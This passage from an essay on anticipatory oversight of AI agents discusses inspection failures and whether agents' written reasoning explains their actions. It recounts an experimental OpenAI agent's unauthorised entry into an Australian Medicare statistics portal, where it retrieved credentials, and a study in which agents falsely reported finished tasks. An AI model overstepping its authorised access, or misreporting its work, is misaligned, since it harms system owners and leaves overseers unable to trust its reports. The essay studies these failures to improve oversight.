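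| Inspection | Whether anyone acted on her reports | How much of the record someone has read, and how soon | When the last inspection took place and what it changed |

Only the leader can recognise some specification failures, because she knows what she owes her students. But she would need the IT manager's figures to see that the agent was turning them away. Translation and compliance failures can look the same to the collaborator, who gets a refusal either way. The IT manager can tell them apart by checking whether the exception reached the agent. She could also change the rule in a closed test environment and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, which is the counterfactual test Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use for tracking.

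An inspection failure is the easiest to overlook. If nobody reads the record, nobody reports a problem, and the leader may take the lack of reports to mean that the work succeeded.

### Whether an agent's written reasoning explains its actions

Many agents write out reasons as they work. These look like the reason explanation Herbert wanted from the hiring system, given for every step. An inspector would find them very useful if they were accurate and complete, but there are grounds for doubting both.

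Kunz and Kuhlmann cite research in which misleading cues changed language models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. Baum and colleagues hold that an explanation is faithful only if the system's outputs robustly respond to the reasons it gives. They also cite *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of working agents, in which some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

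An agent's reasoning may also leave out what matters. In another cited study, language models handled tidy ethical examples well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from a mass of detail. If a student mentions an urgent problem at the end of a long message, the agent may decline the meeting without mentioning the problem in its reasons. Even if every justification is correct, an inspector can't make use of a million of them because there are too many to read.

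Written reasoning is therefore better for finding problems to investigate than for proving that the agent behaved properly. If the agent writes that it treated supervision as low priority, the leader has found a gap in her rules. But she should check the mail server before accepting its statement that it kept a manuscript confidential.

### The Medicare portal and the problem of timing

Inspection protects people only if it happens in time and the result reaches someone who can act. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that one of its models accessed Australian government websites in June 2026 in ways it was not authorised to. The model was an experimental internal one without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. One of its tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

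OpenAI intended the model to use published statistics. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had difficulty finding the information and gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

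Most of the dates below come from government emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Information about the 1 September meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal. Australian agencies don't detect it. |
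| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally. |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. The breach doesn't come up. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline. |
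| 17 September | They brief the responsible minister's senior advisers. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public. |

The email came 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach either. It found the breach in a review of earlier runs, which it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Inspection had failed to catch the breach sooner, and the number of runs helps explain why, since the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

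The other 29 days don't fit any of the four failures. OpenAI had inspected the record and found the problem, but the people affected still didn't know. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

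Kwon's later view is better, because the wait didn't produce a settled account. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement listed them among the things it retrieved. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the minister, Katy Gallagher, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. Meanwhile, Services Australia was comparing its own logs with OpenAI's notification. It could have started that check a month earlier and closed the weakness before anyone else found it.

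The harm seems to have been small. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it. But neither OpenAI nor the government could have known this before the breach was detected.

The initial failure is less clear. The specification was at fault if nothing in the agent's instructions told it to stop when a website refused access, but if it had such an instruction and carried on, it failed to comply. OpenAI's statement that it had not authorised the access is compatible with either. According to OpenAI, the agent was still looking for the spending information throughout, which explains its goal but not why a refusal didn't stop it. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and it says its current monitoring would have called staff to review such activity urgently. Those changes would help in either case.

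### Objections to anticipatory oversight

The most serious of the objections Baum and colleagues discuss to their own proposal is that it may create an illusion of control. Written rules and inspection records look like oversight even if nobody uses them to change what the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that their requirements don't prevent this empty oversight, but reply that they make it easier to recognise, because an outsider can check whether the rules state real reasons and whether anyone looks for patterns across many actions. It would also be useful to ask what the last few inspections changed. A year of inspections with no revisions would mean either that the rules were exceptionally good or that nobody was reading the record carefully.

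Another difficulty is that the leader can't foresee every case, so it is partly luck whether her rules are adequate for the messages that arrive. Baum and colleagues accept this, but they would blame her only if the gap in her rules was her fault.

The proposal also requires the leader to have time to inspect the record and revise the rules. Without support, she may fail even if the system is well designed, and her employer's policies may limit which rules she can write. The students need a recognised way to complain, but they may not know that the agent is refusing them more often than it refuses others.

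Baum and colleagues restrict their account of responsibility to a single person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't yet cover agents that negotiate with one another, or cases where an institution is in charge. Because OpenAI is an institution, the Medicare breach can't test their account, though it can illustrate the four failures.

Finally, the technology may not be ready. The proposal needs a system that preserves the reasons behind the rules, keeps records people can read, and applies revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues judge from the record of working agents that current systems don't yet do this in any substantial sense. They conclude that if high-risk agents can't be overseen effectively without these features, people should wait to deploy them. A correspondence agent may not be high-risk, but a leader who can't get a readable record of what it sends has good reason not to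 give it access to unpublished manuscripts.
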